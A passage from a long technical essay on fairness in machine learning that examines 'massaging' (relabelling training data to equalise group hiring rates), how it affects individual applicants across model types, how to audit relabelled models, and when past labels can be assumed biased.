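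A decision tree gives each applicant the most common outcome in the batch of training records where its questions place them. If a batch holds eleven successes and nine refusals, demoting two men from success to refusal reverses the result for every applicant placed there. Those applicants have the same answers to the tree's questions as the demoted men, but they may differ from them in every other way.

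Changed labels can also alter the questions in the tree, since the program picks the ones that best separate successes from refusals. In the ten invented records, a tree with only one question would use job type before massaging and ethnicity afterwards. If a non-native applies for a board job, the old tree accepts him and the new one refuses him, even though all four past applicants for board jobs succeeded and massaging left their labels unchanged.

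Logistic regression spreads a change more widely still. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a chance between 0 and 1. In its plain form, the program sets the weights so that for every feature

Σ (label − predicted chance) × (value of the feature) = 0

where the sum runs over all past cases. Changing one label upsets these sums. The program has to adjust the weights to restore them, and every applicant's chance depends on the same weights.

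The size of the effect is easiest to see in linear regression, a simpler relative that predicts the label directly. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, write its prediction for a new applicant as

prediction = z₁ × label₁ + z₂ × label₂ + … + zₙ × labelₙ

Each z is the pull of one past case. It depends on people's features but not on anyone's label. With a single feature, such as years of experience, the pull of past case *i* is

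zᵢ = 1/n + (x − mean) × (xᵢ − mean) / S

where x is the new applicant's experience, xᵢ is the past applicant's, and S is the sum of all the squared differences from the mean.

Suppose there are five past applicants, with one to five years of experience. The three with the most experience got the job. The one with three years is a woman, so massaging passes over her and demotes the man with four. (To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out the matching promotion.)

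| Years of experience | Original label | Original prediction | New label | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | **0** | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, a new applicant with four years still gets the job, although he matches the demoted man exactly. A new applicant with three years now fails, although the only past applicant like him succeeded and her label is unchanged. Boswell and Prakash assume that massaging changes the labels of the cases Plato resembles, but he can lose even if those labels stay the same.

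Kim and colleagues also tested whether changing a few training labels and retraining a neural network could reverse its decision about a particular person. On three small data sets, they allowed only one change and tried every eligible label. One change was enough for 3 of 10 people in salary data, 24 of 121 in student data and 38 of 182 in German credit data. On four larger data sets, they allowed changes to at most 0.1% of the labels and found changes that reversed the decision for between 9% and 22% of people. They probably missed others, because they could not try every combination.

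These figures come from label changes chosen to reverse one particular person's result. Massaging doesn't choose labels that way, so the figures can't be used to predict how many people it would affect. But massaging changes far more labels, and in the census experiment it changed 8.6% of the total.

### Why some learners pass on more of the change

A learner is unstable if small changes in its training data can change its predictions a lot. Decision trees are unstable, as the switch from job type to ethnicity illustrates. Naive Bayes is more stable because it builds its factors from counts over the whole data set. Kamiran and Calders noticed that massaging seemed to carry over better to trees, where both the gap and the accuracy fell further than for naive Bayes.

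In their nearest-neighbour experiment, both the gap and the accuracy rose with *k*, which fits this pattern. A larger *k* makes the model more stable, so the massaged labels affect its decisions less.

There are two likely reasons. First, a stable learner averages over many labels, which limits the effect of deliberate changes just as it limits the effect of errors. Second, massaging makes as many promotions as demotions, so in a large vote they tend to cancel out. If all the past cases voted, the count would be the same as before. But a vote among three neighbours may include a demoted man and no promoted woman, so nothing offsets the demotion.

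Stability does not determine whether the final gap will be zero. If a logistic regression uses sex as an input, fitting its weights makes the men's average predicted chance exactly equal to their rate of favourable labels, and the same holds for women. Massaging equalises those two rates, so the average chances are equal too, at least in the training data. But the parity gap depends on the share of each group with a predicted chance above 50%, and those shares can differ even when the averages are equal. If the model doesn't use sex as an input, even the averages may differ.

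### When the model cannot see the group

Lipton and colleagues apply the term "disparate learning processes" to methods that use group membership to train a group-blind model. They count the original version of massaging as one of these methods.

Their main theorem concerns accuracy. Suppose an employer has fixed the share of each group it will accept, and knows each person's chance of a favourable label given their features and group. Accepting someone with a 70% chance adds to expected accuracy, and accepting someone with a 30% chance reduces it by the same amount. The most accurate rule therefore accepts the people with the highest chances in each group, which means a separate cut-off for each. A group-blind rule with the same acceptance rates is less accurate unless it makes the same decisions. This is also true if the total number of acceptances is fixed, or if the employer may not refuse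 any woman it would have accepted without the correction.

The best rule reaches parity by accepting the refused women with the highest chances and refusing the accepted men with the lowest. Massaging selects labels to change in much the same order. But it changes them in the training data, and a group-blind model must then reproduce those changes without sex as an input.

Suppose 50 men and 50 women have the same experience, and the employer hired half of each. Massaging changes the labels of the 25 successful men to unfavourable and those of the 25 rejected women to favourable. Forty of the women and ten of the men have long hair. Hair length had nothing to do with success in the original records, but in the altered ones 40 of the 50 long-haired people have a favourable label, compared with 10 of the 50 short-haired people. A model given hair length but not sex will learn to accept long-haired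 people and reject short-haired people. It will reject the ten short-haired women, whom massaging was supposed to help, and accept ten men because of their hair.

Lipton and colleagues' hiring simulation produced this result with a different method. They simulated 2,000 people, trained the model on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. Their formula for past hiring gave someone with 9 years of experience about a 5% chance of a job and someone with 12 years about a 99% chance. The corrected model accepted women at 105% of the men's rate, slightly above parity. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience to be hired under the old practice.

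The researchers then used real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university, covering about 9,000 people over 11 years. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to refusals. They trained one logistic regression on the biased labels and another with the correction. Features such as country and field of interest only weakly predicted sex. Even so, of the 43 people whom the correction moved from admission to refusal, five were women whose other features looked more typical of men. Many of the people who gained from the correction were men whose features looked more typical of women.

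The correction did little for the group either. Women's admission rate rose from 71.4% of the men's rate to 77.6%, and the method could not raise it further. On three of five public data sets, the method brought the protected group's rate closer to the other group's. On the other two it widened the difference slightly, and on one of these, which covers credit card defaults, accuracy also fell from 82% to 74%.

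All these experiments used the same correction, a training constraint by Zafar and colleagues that limits how closely the model's output can follow sex. None used relabelling, but the theorem still applies because it covers every group-blind rule, regardless of the training method. However, the theorem measures accuracy against the recorded labels, which an employer that relabels has reason to distrust.

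By contrast, no theorem shows that the harm to short-haired women must occur. It requires features that partly reveal sex and a learner that uses them. Both are common, and massaging makes the learner more likely to use such features. Nobody seems to have measured how often the harm occurs after massaging on real data, so anyone who relabels should check their model for it.

### Auditing a relabelled model

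The check needs the original records, the altered ones and a set of applicants whom neither model saw in training.

1. Train the same kind of model on each version of the records, with the same settings. Adjust the pass marks so that both models accept the same number of people.
2. Repeat the training several times on each version, with different random starting points if the program uses them. This shows how many results change by chance, without any relabelling.
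3. List the applicants whose result differs between the two versions, with their group and the direction of the change.
4. Compare each person on the list with their nearest neighbours, using a similarity metric chosen beforehand.
5. Check whether the order of people within each group has changed.

The adjustment in the first step matters because corrections often change how many people a model accepts. On census data where 23.9% of people have a high income, Goethals and colleagues found that one correction gave a favourable prediction to 0.5% of people and another to 39.3%. Without the adjustment, an auditor would mistake a drop in the overall acceptance rate for an effect on particular people.

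In the fourth step, the choice of neighbours determines which complaint the auditor is testing. The auditor uses similar past cases with their original labels to test comparison (a), similar current applicants from the other group to test (b), and similar current applicants from the applicant's own group to test (c).

The usual summary of how a model treats neighbours is the consistency score:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decision for person i − average decision for i's k nearest neighbours|

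A decision is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and *n* is the number of people. The score is 1 if everyone gets the same decision as their neighbours. In the next example, six people apply, *k* is 2, and the metric uses only years of experience.

| Applicant | Years | Decision before | Decision after | Neighbours' average after | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
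| B | 2 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 8 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| F | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before relabelling, everyone gets the same result as their neighbours and the score is 1. Afterwards, the differences between people and their neighbours add up to 4, so the score is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33. Both models accept three people, and only two results have changed, which the auditor can find in the last column.

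The score can stay the same when a model's decisions change, as the thirteen identical applicants from the earlier example show. The group-blind model accepts them all before massaging and refuses them all afterwards, but it scores 1 both times. If each person's neighbours are the other twelve, the model that sees sex scores 0.62 both times, because massaging only reverses which sex it accepts. The list in step 3 would show both changes.

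The unfairness score also depends heavily on the metric used to judge how similar two people are. If the metric includes hair length, a short-haired woman is no longer a close neighbour of a long-haired man with the same experience, and part of the unfairness disappears from the score. Auditors should leave out of the metric any feature they would not accept as a reason for a refusal, even if the model uses it.

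Kim and colleagues' method could help an applicant on the list find out which changed labels led to his rejection. They rank training labels by their influence and by how similarly the network processes the applicant and the person whose label it is, then change the top-ranked labels and retrain. An auditor could run the same search on massaged records, restoring original labels until the applicant's result changes back. On census data, their search took a little over three minutes per person. Established methods for estimating the influence of training data took from just under one hour to 70 hours per person on the much smaller student data set.

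Published audits of this kind are rare. There seem to be no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that relabel data to reach parity and then measure individual fairness before and after. Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched for work combining group and individual fairness, and found that many papers mention both in their introductions but build only one into the method. They list just two works in the category that covers relabelling and other changes to the data. Newer relabelling methods still concentrate on groups. The fairness term in the formula that *GFLC* (2025) uses to choose labels measures how much each label would change the ratio between the groups' acceptance rates. Anyone judging a relabelled system will therefore probably have to produce their own evidence.

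### Arbitrary changes between equally fair models

The second step of the audit guards against a separate problem. Krco and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy and group fairness disagreed about individuals. If an applicant's rejection depends on which of these models the employer happened to train, it is partly arbitrary.

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that correcting for group fairness can increase disagreement between models about individuals. This can happen when a method considers only accuracy and group fairness, even if both measures look good. The researchers recommend reporting arbitrariness as a third measure. To reduce it, they combine the predictions of several models, which they prove makes the results more consistent.

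The arbitrariness affects some groups more than others. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) measures how often models trained in the same way agree about a person. On a set of face photographs, low agreement was twice as common among Asian people as in any other racial group. On German credit data, disagreement rose when the researchers adjusted the pass marks to make the model equally accurate for each group.

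*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) examines who gets a different result when an organisation is willing to accept a slightly less accurate model. Even a small tolerance changed many individual results, and people near the pass mark were the most likely to be affected. When the researchers chose the model for its fairness, members of the smaller group were also affected more often, because each change in a small group moves its average further.

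Massaging has a similar tendency because it makes equal numbers of promotions and demotions, and so relabels a larger share of the smaller group. In the census data, the 2,106 pairs include 13% of the women and 6.5% of the men. Massaging picks labels by a fixed rule, but the final model may still vary between runs, particularly if the learner is unstable. An auditor has to separate this variation from the effect of the relabelling.

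### Order within groups

The last step of the audit compares the order in which the two models rank people of the same group. Goethals and colleagues used a standard measure, Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's tau is 1 if the order of scores within a group is unchanged and −1 if it is completely reversed. The five women in the ten invented records have four different sets of features, which makes six pairs. Massaging and retraining reversed one of these pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For the men it is 1, although the non-native man's score fell from 69% to 17%. Tau doesn't measure the size of such changes, so an auditor should also check how far each person's score has moved.

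Goethals and colleagues tested seven corrections on neural networks, all at their default settings. Some of their other results were more extreme than the census results reported earlier. On data about reoffending, a correction that trains the model against a second model that predicts people's group left tau above 0.92 in both groups. On data about law students, another correction nearly reversed the order, with values of −0.87 and −0.74. It also usually ranked students who passed the bar exam below those who failed, which suggests that the method failed on that data.

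Three of the seven corrections adjust decisions after training and leave the scores unchanged, so their tau is 1. But one of these changes the decisions for randomly chosen people within each group, so a strong applicant can lose his place to a weaker one from his own group. The auditor therefore has to check the order of the decisions as well as that of the scores.

A new ranking can be better than the old one. Goethals and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a model ranked someone with a favourable label above someone without one. On the census data, the correction with the opponent raised this rate slightly for both sexes. The test assumes that the labels are right, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is of little use to an employer that relabelled its data because it thought the labels were wrong.

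An employer with better evidence, such as later job performance, can use a check from *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023). The check divides people into bands by score. Within each group, a higher band should never have a smaller share of people who turn out to be qualified than a lower band. If it does, a cut-off between those bands accepts the group's weaker candidates and refuses its stronger ones.

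Okati and colleagues tried this on American census data, using employment as a rough proxy for qualification and a model with no fairness correction. With 15 bands, more than 30% of non-citizens were in a band that scored below a less qualified band from their own group, while the figure for people born in the United States was close to zero. Some misranking within minority groups can therefore exist before anyone changes a label, and an auditor who checks only the relabelled model would blame massaging for all of it.

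What reordering says about the employer's assumptions is the subject of a theorem by Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* They suppose that everyone has a fair chance of the favourable outcome, which nobody can observe, and a recorded chance, which bias may have distorted. They then ask when separate cut-offs on the recorded chances can reproduce every best decision based on the fair ones. For two outcomes, this is possible exactly when the following holds for any two people x and y in the same group:

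if fair chance of x ≤ fair chance of y, then recorded chance of x ≤ recorded chance of y

Bias may push a whole group down, by different amounts at different levels, but it must not change the order of people within the group. If bias has put a stronger woman below a weaker one, a fair rule may accept only the stronger. No single cut-off for women can do that, because any cut-off low enough to admit her also admits the weaker one. Anyone with a recorded chance of 0% or 100% must also have the same fair chance.

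Favier and Calders give an example of bias that does swap the order of two people. Two men send their CVs to an employer whose screening model is biased towards men. One refers to himself as "he" and the other as "I". The first is easier to identify as a man, so the model ranks him higher. A fair correction would have to move the second man up relative to the first.

They conclude that a method which reorders people within a group is consistent only with bias of this second kind. Many methods nevertheless try to stay as close to the recorded data as possible, which makes sense only if the recorded order is sound. They make a similar objection to earlier proofs that separate cut-offs are best, including one that Lipton and colleagues build on. Those proofs define "best" by the recorded data, and so assume that bias does not change the order within each group.

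Massaging also relies on the recorded order, since it assumes the ranker's scores are a good enough guide within each sex. If the retrained model then reorders the men, the employer has relied on the old order to choose which labels to change but not to choose applicants. If the ranker and the final model are different kinds of model, they might order the men differently for reasons unrelated to relabelling, so the audit compares the same kind of model with and without relabelling.

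An employer that accepts such reordering should be able to identify the people the old process ranked too low within their own sex. The non-native man in the ten invented records was arguably one of them, but massaging moved him further down.

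## When the past decisions were themselves unfair

If the men in S got their jobs because the employer preferred men, the employer can reply to Plato that he is asking to benefit from the same preference, and that the past decisions he cites had already treated like cases unlike.

This reply defeats the argument that Plato must succeed merely because similar men did, but it doesn't show that he should fail. Women with the same features can also cite the men in S, and the employer could satisfy everyone by accepting them all. To justify refusing Plato, the employer has to show either that it should have refused the men in S or that there are too few jobs for everyone.

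### Wrongly refused or wrongly accepted

People who call old hiring records biased may be claiming that the employer refused women it should have accepted, which supports promotion, or that it accepted men it should have refused, which supports demotion. Massaging makes equal numbers of both changes, so it treats both claims as true to the same extent.

Evidence that women were wrongly rejected does not show that men were wrongly hired. Suppose an employer hires every man who passes a professional exam but turns away a third of the women who pass. Every man it hired was qualified, so the records need promotions but no demotions. A new male applicant who passes has a good claim to a job based on his own result, regardless of how other applicants were treated.

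A shortage of jobs connects the two claims. Suppose 120 men and 120 women passed the exam, and the employer filled 200 jobs with all 120 men and 80 of the women. A fair employer with no way to rank those who passed would have hired about 100 of each. So about 20 jobs that should have gone to women went to men, although all the men were qualified. Massaging produces the fair totals of 100 and 100.

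But there were no particular twenty men who should have been refused. In a fair draw, each man who passed would have had a five in six chance of a job. Massaging demotes the twenty with the lowest scores, and the trained model may then refuse every new man who resembles them. The past unfairness justifies lowering Plato's chance from certainty to five in six, but not to zero. An employer may refuse the weakest qualified people if its ranking measures merit and not the old preference. Jobs must also still be scarce. If the employer has since doubled its workforce, it can't refuse a new man because jobs were scarce ten years ago.

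*FAIRLABEL*, an Amazon paper by Sengamedu and Pham, treats the two claims separately. Its FairMin procedure trains a model only on the advantaged group's records, applies it to the protected group, and changes refusals to acceptances where the model would accept. An optional procedure, FairMaj, trains a model on the protected group's records and changes advantaged-group members' acceptances to refusals where that model would refuse. The order matters when using FairMaj, because it applies to men the standard the employer applied to women. If the employer wrongly refused many women and nobody has corrected their labels first, FairMaj will relabel qualified men as refused.

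### Two assumptions about the records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the construct space, the qualities a decision should depend on, from the observed space, the information in the records. A college may want to select for potential or perseverance, but it has exam scores and survey answers. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim that a decision is fair depends on an assumption about it, and they describe two such assumptions.

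**"What you see is what you get"** is the assumption that the records can be trusted: two people's recorded distance differs from their true distance by at most a small amount δ. If a decision rule changes the recorded distances by at most δ′, it changes the true ones by at most δ + δ′, so truly similar people receive similar treatment. On this assumption, Plato really is like the people in S, and massaging is unfair to him because it deliberately separates similar people.

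**"We're all equal"** is the assumption that the groups have almost the same distribution of true ability, and that any large difference in the records is a distortion. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, where the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. A model trained on arrests would lead to unjustifiably longer sentences for that group. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds, a rule that gives the groups equal outcomes does not discriminate. They classify methods that aim for a parity gap of zero, including Kamiran and Calders's, under this assumption, and interpret changes to training data as attempts to reconstruct the construct space.

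Either assumption harms someone if it is wrong. Suppose one group really is somewhat stronger, but the records exaggerate its lead. As Friedler and colleagues point out, full parity then gives some members of the stronger group worse outcomes than less able people in the other group. Treating people with similar records alike harms the other group, because it preserves the exaggeration.

"We're all equal" is also too weak to justify massaging. It concerns whole groups, so it doesn't determine which labels are wrong, or whether the employer should have hired women at the men's rate, men at the women's rate, or both at some rate in between.

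### Counting corrected and corrupted labels

The calculations in this part are not from the literature, but they use Kamiran and Calders's formula. An employer's records cover 200 men and 200 women, of whom it hired 120 men and 80 women. The gap in hiring rates is 20 percentage points, so massaging changes M = 0.2 × 200 × 200 / 400 = 20 pairs of labels. Assume the employer has room for everyone who is qualified, so a label is correct if it matches the person's qualification. The same records could have come from very different histories. In the table below, massaging has the benefit of a perfect ranker, which always picks a wrong label to change if one is available.

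| What really happened | Wrong labels before | Corrected | Corrupted | Wrong labels after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of each group qualified; 40 women wrongly refused | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 of each qualified; 20 women wrongly refused, 20 men wrongly accepted | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 of each qualified; 40 men wrongly accepted | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 120 men and 80 women qualified; no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

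The groups are equally qualified in the first three rows, but massaging repairs the records only when the employer made as many mistakes in favour of men as it made against women. If its only mistake was to refuse qualified women, changing a woman's label from refused to accepted corrects one label at best, and the matching change to a man's label makes a correct label wrong.

A real ranker does worse. In the history where the employer refused 40 of the 120 qualified women, suppose the records contain one useful feature, an exam grade that is either high or low. In each group, 100 people have a high grade, of whom 90 are qualified, and 100 have a low grade, of whom 30 are qualified.

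| Group and grade | People | Qualified | Hired | Labelled hired after massaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Men, low | 100 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Women, high | 100 | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| Women, low | 100 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Massaging promotes 20 of the 40 refused women with high grades. Thirty of those 40 were qualified, so if the ranker breaks ties at random, about 15 promotions are correct and 5 are mistakes. It also demotes 20 men with low grades, all of whom were qualified. Massaging therefore fixes about 15 wrong labels but introduces about 25 new ones, raising the total from 40 to about 50.

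The extra errors bring no benefit here. A model that follows the majority accepts everyone with a high grade and refuses everyone with a low one, whether or not it uses sex as an input and whether or not anyone has massaged the data.

The result changes if the employer refused half of the qualified women instead of a third. Only 45 of the 100 women with high grades then have a favourable label, so a model that uses sex as an input refuses every woman. The gap in the labels is 30 points, and massaging changes 30 pairs. The number of wrong labels rises from 60 to about 71, but 75 of the women with high grades now have a favourable label, so the model accepts all 100. Its accuracy in predicting people's true qualifications rises from 60% to 80%. If there are enough jobs, no new male applicant is worse off, because the model already refused men with low grades and still accepts men with high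 ones.

So massaging can make the labels worse and the model better. This is the most favourable case for the reply to Plato, and in it he has no complaint, because massaging changed nothing for men like him. (A group-blind model would have reached the same decisions without massaging, since men and women have the same grades in this example.)

Nobody can draw up such tables for real records, because that requires knowing who was qualified. Sengamedu and Pham say that their method's correction and error rates can't be measured on real data, so they created artificial data, changed some labels to simulate bias, and checked how many the method found. It corrected 86.7% of the changed labels, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on both groups together, but it also promoted slightly more people by mistake.

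### What the formal results assume

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyse the point at which biased labels mislead a model. In their setting, the best possible rule is wrong about a share η of the people it accepts and the same share of those it refuses, among both women and men. The rule also accepts the same proportion of each group. An employer then changes the label of each truly successful woman to a refusal with probability ν, regardless of her features. The men's labels are all correct.

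Of the women the best rule would accept, a fraction (1 − η)(1 − ν) still have a favourable label. Once this fraction falls below a half, a model that uses sex as an input is most accurate on the biased data if it refuses all of these women. With η at 0.1, this happens when ν passes 44%, which is why the results in the example above changed so much when ν rose from a third to a half.

Blum and Stangl's remedy is a constraint called equal opportunity. Among people whose recorded label is favourable, the model must accept the same share of men and women. The women who kept their favourable labels are a random sample of those who deserved them, so the best rule passes this test even on biased data. A model that refuses all women passes only if it refuses all men too, which would cost it a lot of accuracy. If *r* is the protected group's share of the data, the constraint recovers the best rule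 whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

With groups of equal size and η at 0.1, it works until the employer has refused about 89% of the women who deserved acceptance.

Blum and Stangl also conclude that a statistical parity constraint fails, but their worked counterexample deletes the records of successful women, which makes the best rule appear to accept unequal shares of men and women in the remaining data. Their conclusion doesn't follow if the only fault is changed labels, because everyone's features are still in the data and the best rule still accepts equal shares. Refusing more people from both groups then adds errors at the rate given by the left side of the formula, so parity recovers the best rule under the same condition.

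They also prove that reweighting can correct for changed labels. In the records with 120 hired men and 80 hired women, each hired woman would count as 2.25 people, which makes the ratio of hired to refused the same for both sexes. This leaves the men's records unchanged. But reweighting fails if records are also missing. Suppose 20 of 80 women were qualified, the employer marked 10 of those 20 as refused, and the files of 40 unqualified women have disappeared. The records now show 10 hired women out of 40. If a quarter of the men were hired too, there is no gap, so neither reweighting nor massaging helps the ten qualified women who were marked as refused.

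These results depend on strong assumptions, including unlimited data and bias that affects qualified women at random. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the equal opportunity result to any distribution of people, but still assumes that the most accurate rule is fair and robust.

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* assumes instead that the person who assigned the labels wanted to be accurate but favoured one group. The biased chances of a favourable label are then as close as possible to the fair ones, given the size of the bias. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probabilities. For statistical parity with two groups of equal size, this means that bias multiplies every man's odds by some factor and divides every woman's odds by the same factor. If the factor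 is 2, a man and a woman who both deserved a 60% chance end up with 75% and 43%.

This picture assumes that men gain as women lose, which makes both claims true. Blum and Stangl's picture assumes only the claim about women. The difference matters to Plato because one correction lowers his chances and the other doesn't, and we can't tell from the parity gap which picture fits.

The paper proves that suitable weights cancel the bias exactly, so that training on the weighted data amounts to training on the fair labels for a slightly different mix of people. In its clearest test, the researchers changed the labels of a randomly chosen 20% of images of handwritten digits to "2" and set a target of 10% for the share of twos in the method's answers. Accuracy was 88.18% without a correction, 96.16% with the weights and 97.85% with the true labels. The researchers knew the right share of twos, whereas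 an employer seldom knows what its hiring rates should have been.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested the common belief that fairness reduces accuracy. They simulated data based on COMPAS, a set of American records on reoffending, so that they had both true and biased labels. They then trained models that differed only in how strongly they enforced parity. The fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the true ones. The example with grades shows the same pattern. When the employer has refused half of the qualified women, massaging lowers the model's accuracy on the recorded labels from 75% to 72.5% but raises its true accuracy by 20 percentage points.

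The small losses of accuracy that Kamiran and Calders measured therefore don't prove that massaging made predictions worse or better. Wick and colleagues built "we're all equal" into their simulation by making the true labels independent of group, and they warn that enforcing parity could reduce accuracy where groups differ. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines the results and finds that the reweighting method in the comparison failed to deal with label bias, so Blum and Stangl's proof about reweighting doesn't guarantee that it works outside their setting.

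### Relabelling by comparison with similar people

Massaging decides how many labels to change from the gap between groups. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, start from individuals. Situation testing is a method from discrimination law that compares pairs of people who are alike except for a characteristic such as sex. Luong and colleagues imitate it with past records:

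1. Take a woman whom the employer refused.
2. Find the *k* men and the *k* other women most similar to her.
3. Subtract the share of those women who were accepted from the share of those men who were.
4. If the difference is large enough, treat her refusal as discriminatory and change her label before training.

In the example where the employer refused a third of the qualified women, it hired 90% of men with high grades and 60% of women with high grades, a difference of 30 points. Among people with low grades, the difference is 10 points. If the threshold is 20 points and each woman's neighbours match these averages, the method promotes all 40 refused women with high grades and nobody else. This corrects 30 labels and makes 10 correct ones wrong, so the total number of wrong labels falls from 40 to 20, whereas massaging raised it to 50. The overall hiring gap between men and women also closes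 completely in this example, though the method doesn't guarantee that.

This kind of relabelling serves the principle Plato appeals to. It changes a refusal only where the employer accepted similar people outside the group, and it leaves every man's label alone. But it can go too far. Among applicants with high grades, all the women now count as hired, compared with 90% of the men, so the ten refused men could complain, as the women could before, that they were treated worse than similar applicants of the other sex.

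The method also relies on the employer having judged men correctly. The records would be the same if only 60 of the women and 60 of the men with high grades were qualified and the employer had been too lenient with men. The method would then apply the same low standard to women, promoting 40 who were unqualified and doubling the number of wrong labels from 40 to 80.

It also cannot help where there is nobody to compare with. In Kamiran and Calders's ten records, all three refused women had applied for education jobs, and no man had. It also needs a similarity metric, which is difficult to choose. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns the weight of each feature from data. That saves work, but weights learned from old decisions may reflect whatever the old decision-makers cared about.

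### When the labels are accurate

Kamiran and Calders describe another case, in which the reply to Plato is unavailable. A bank wants to predict who will repay a mortgage. Some borrowers who lose their jobs can get help from their families, which lowers the risk of default, but the bank has no record of this. If such help is more common in one ethnic group, ethnicity becomes a proxy for it. The labels are accurate, and the gap between groups reflects a real difference in repayment.

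Suppose 95% of borrowers with family support repay and 70% of those without it do. In the majority group 80% have support, and in the minority 40%, so the repayment rates are 90% and 80%. With 100 borrowers in each group, massaging relabels five people who repaid as having defaulted and five who defaulted as having repaid. All ten new labels are false, so the changes can't be defended as corrections.

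The bank still may not use ethnicity. A minority applicant with family support has a 95% chance of repaying, but a model that relies on ethnicity gives her 80%. Kamiran and Calders call such profiling unacceptable even though it makes economic sense. Massaging brings both groups' average to 85%, which still underestimates her and overestimates a majority applicant without support. Asking applicants about support, if the bank can do so fairly, would address the actual problem. Kamiran and Calders themselves say that where the labels are correct, aiming for accuracy is "clearly the right thing to do".

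There may still be a case for parity. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which groups do differ but the decision-maker should ignore differences that people couldn't control. A bank could adopt parity for that reason, just as a college might adjust its similarity metric. The bank would then be allocating loans by its own principle, and it would owe a refused applicant a defence of that principle rather than the explanation that people like him had succeeded through favouritism, which it could no longer give.

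### Finding out which situation applies

A comparison of similar men and women is the easiest evidence to get from old records. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) extends Luong and colleagues' method to cases where a person's group has affected their other features. Suppose an employer gave women fewer chances to gain experience. An ordinary test compares a woman who has six years of experience with men who have six. Counterfactual situation testing first estimates how much experience she would have if she were a man, perhaps eight years, and compares her with men who have eight. In two classification tasks, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) found that this uncovered more cases of discrimination than the ordinary test. The estimate comes from a causal model of how sex affects experience, so somebody has to be able to defend that model.

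Both tests can show that an employer treated similar people differently, but not whether it was too harsh on women or too lenient with men, so they can't justify demotions. An employer needs evidence about people's later outcomes to do that.

Later job performance is the obvious source of evidence. If many of the men with borderline scores did badly in the job, the employer probably accepted some it should have refused. If the women it only just hired did better than the men it only just hired, it probably held women to a higher standard. Performance reviews can carry the same prejudice as hiring decisions, though, so measures such as sales or completed repairs are safer. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) calls a recorded outcome that stands in for the quality of interest a "proxy label". It gives the example of semester grades, which may be higher in one group than in another with the same potential.

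Performance data has a more serious gap, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The employer knows how the people it hired performed, but not how those it refused would have done. It can therefore check for wrongful acceptances much more easily than for wrongful refusals, although the usual reason for relabelling is the claim that it refused qualified women. A standard remedy gives extra weight to hired people who were unlikely to get the job. If the employer hired one in ten applicants of some kind, each person hired counts as ten applicants. Estimates become unreliable when the chance of being hired was very small, because a handful of people then represent hundreds.

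Differences between decision-makers can also help show whether past decisions were unfair. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a medical survey in which one interviewer records anxiety more readily than the others, so patients in that interviewer's region look unusually anxious. Similarly, if applicants were randomly assigned to hiring managers and the gap between groups is 30 points for one manager and 5 for another, the applicants probably didn't cause the difference. The employer still has to find out which manager was right.

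How much bias the labels contain also matters. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) reports tests on face photographs with known amounts of label bias. When the amount rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the parity gap of an ordinarily trained model rose from about 6 points to 25, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 77%. None of four existing methods tested brought the larger gap below 22 points. An employer that can estimate only a range for its bias should try corrections at both ends of the range and see whose results change.

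The employer could get the most direct evidence by offering trial periods to a random selection of borderline applicants, men and women, whom its model would refuse. If the women do well and the men do not, the employer has grounds for promoting women's labels. If both do well, its standard was too strict for everyone, and demoting men like Plato would add to the mistakes.

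## Choosing a method that reaches parity with less harm to individuals

An employer that knows which mistakes its records contain still has to choose a correction. A useful test is what each method does to the new applicant, and whether he can find out why. In the ten invented records, he is the non-native man with a high school education who wants a healthcare job. The original model scored him at 69% and accepted him, but massaging lowered his score to 17%.

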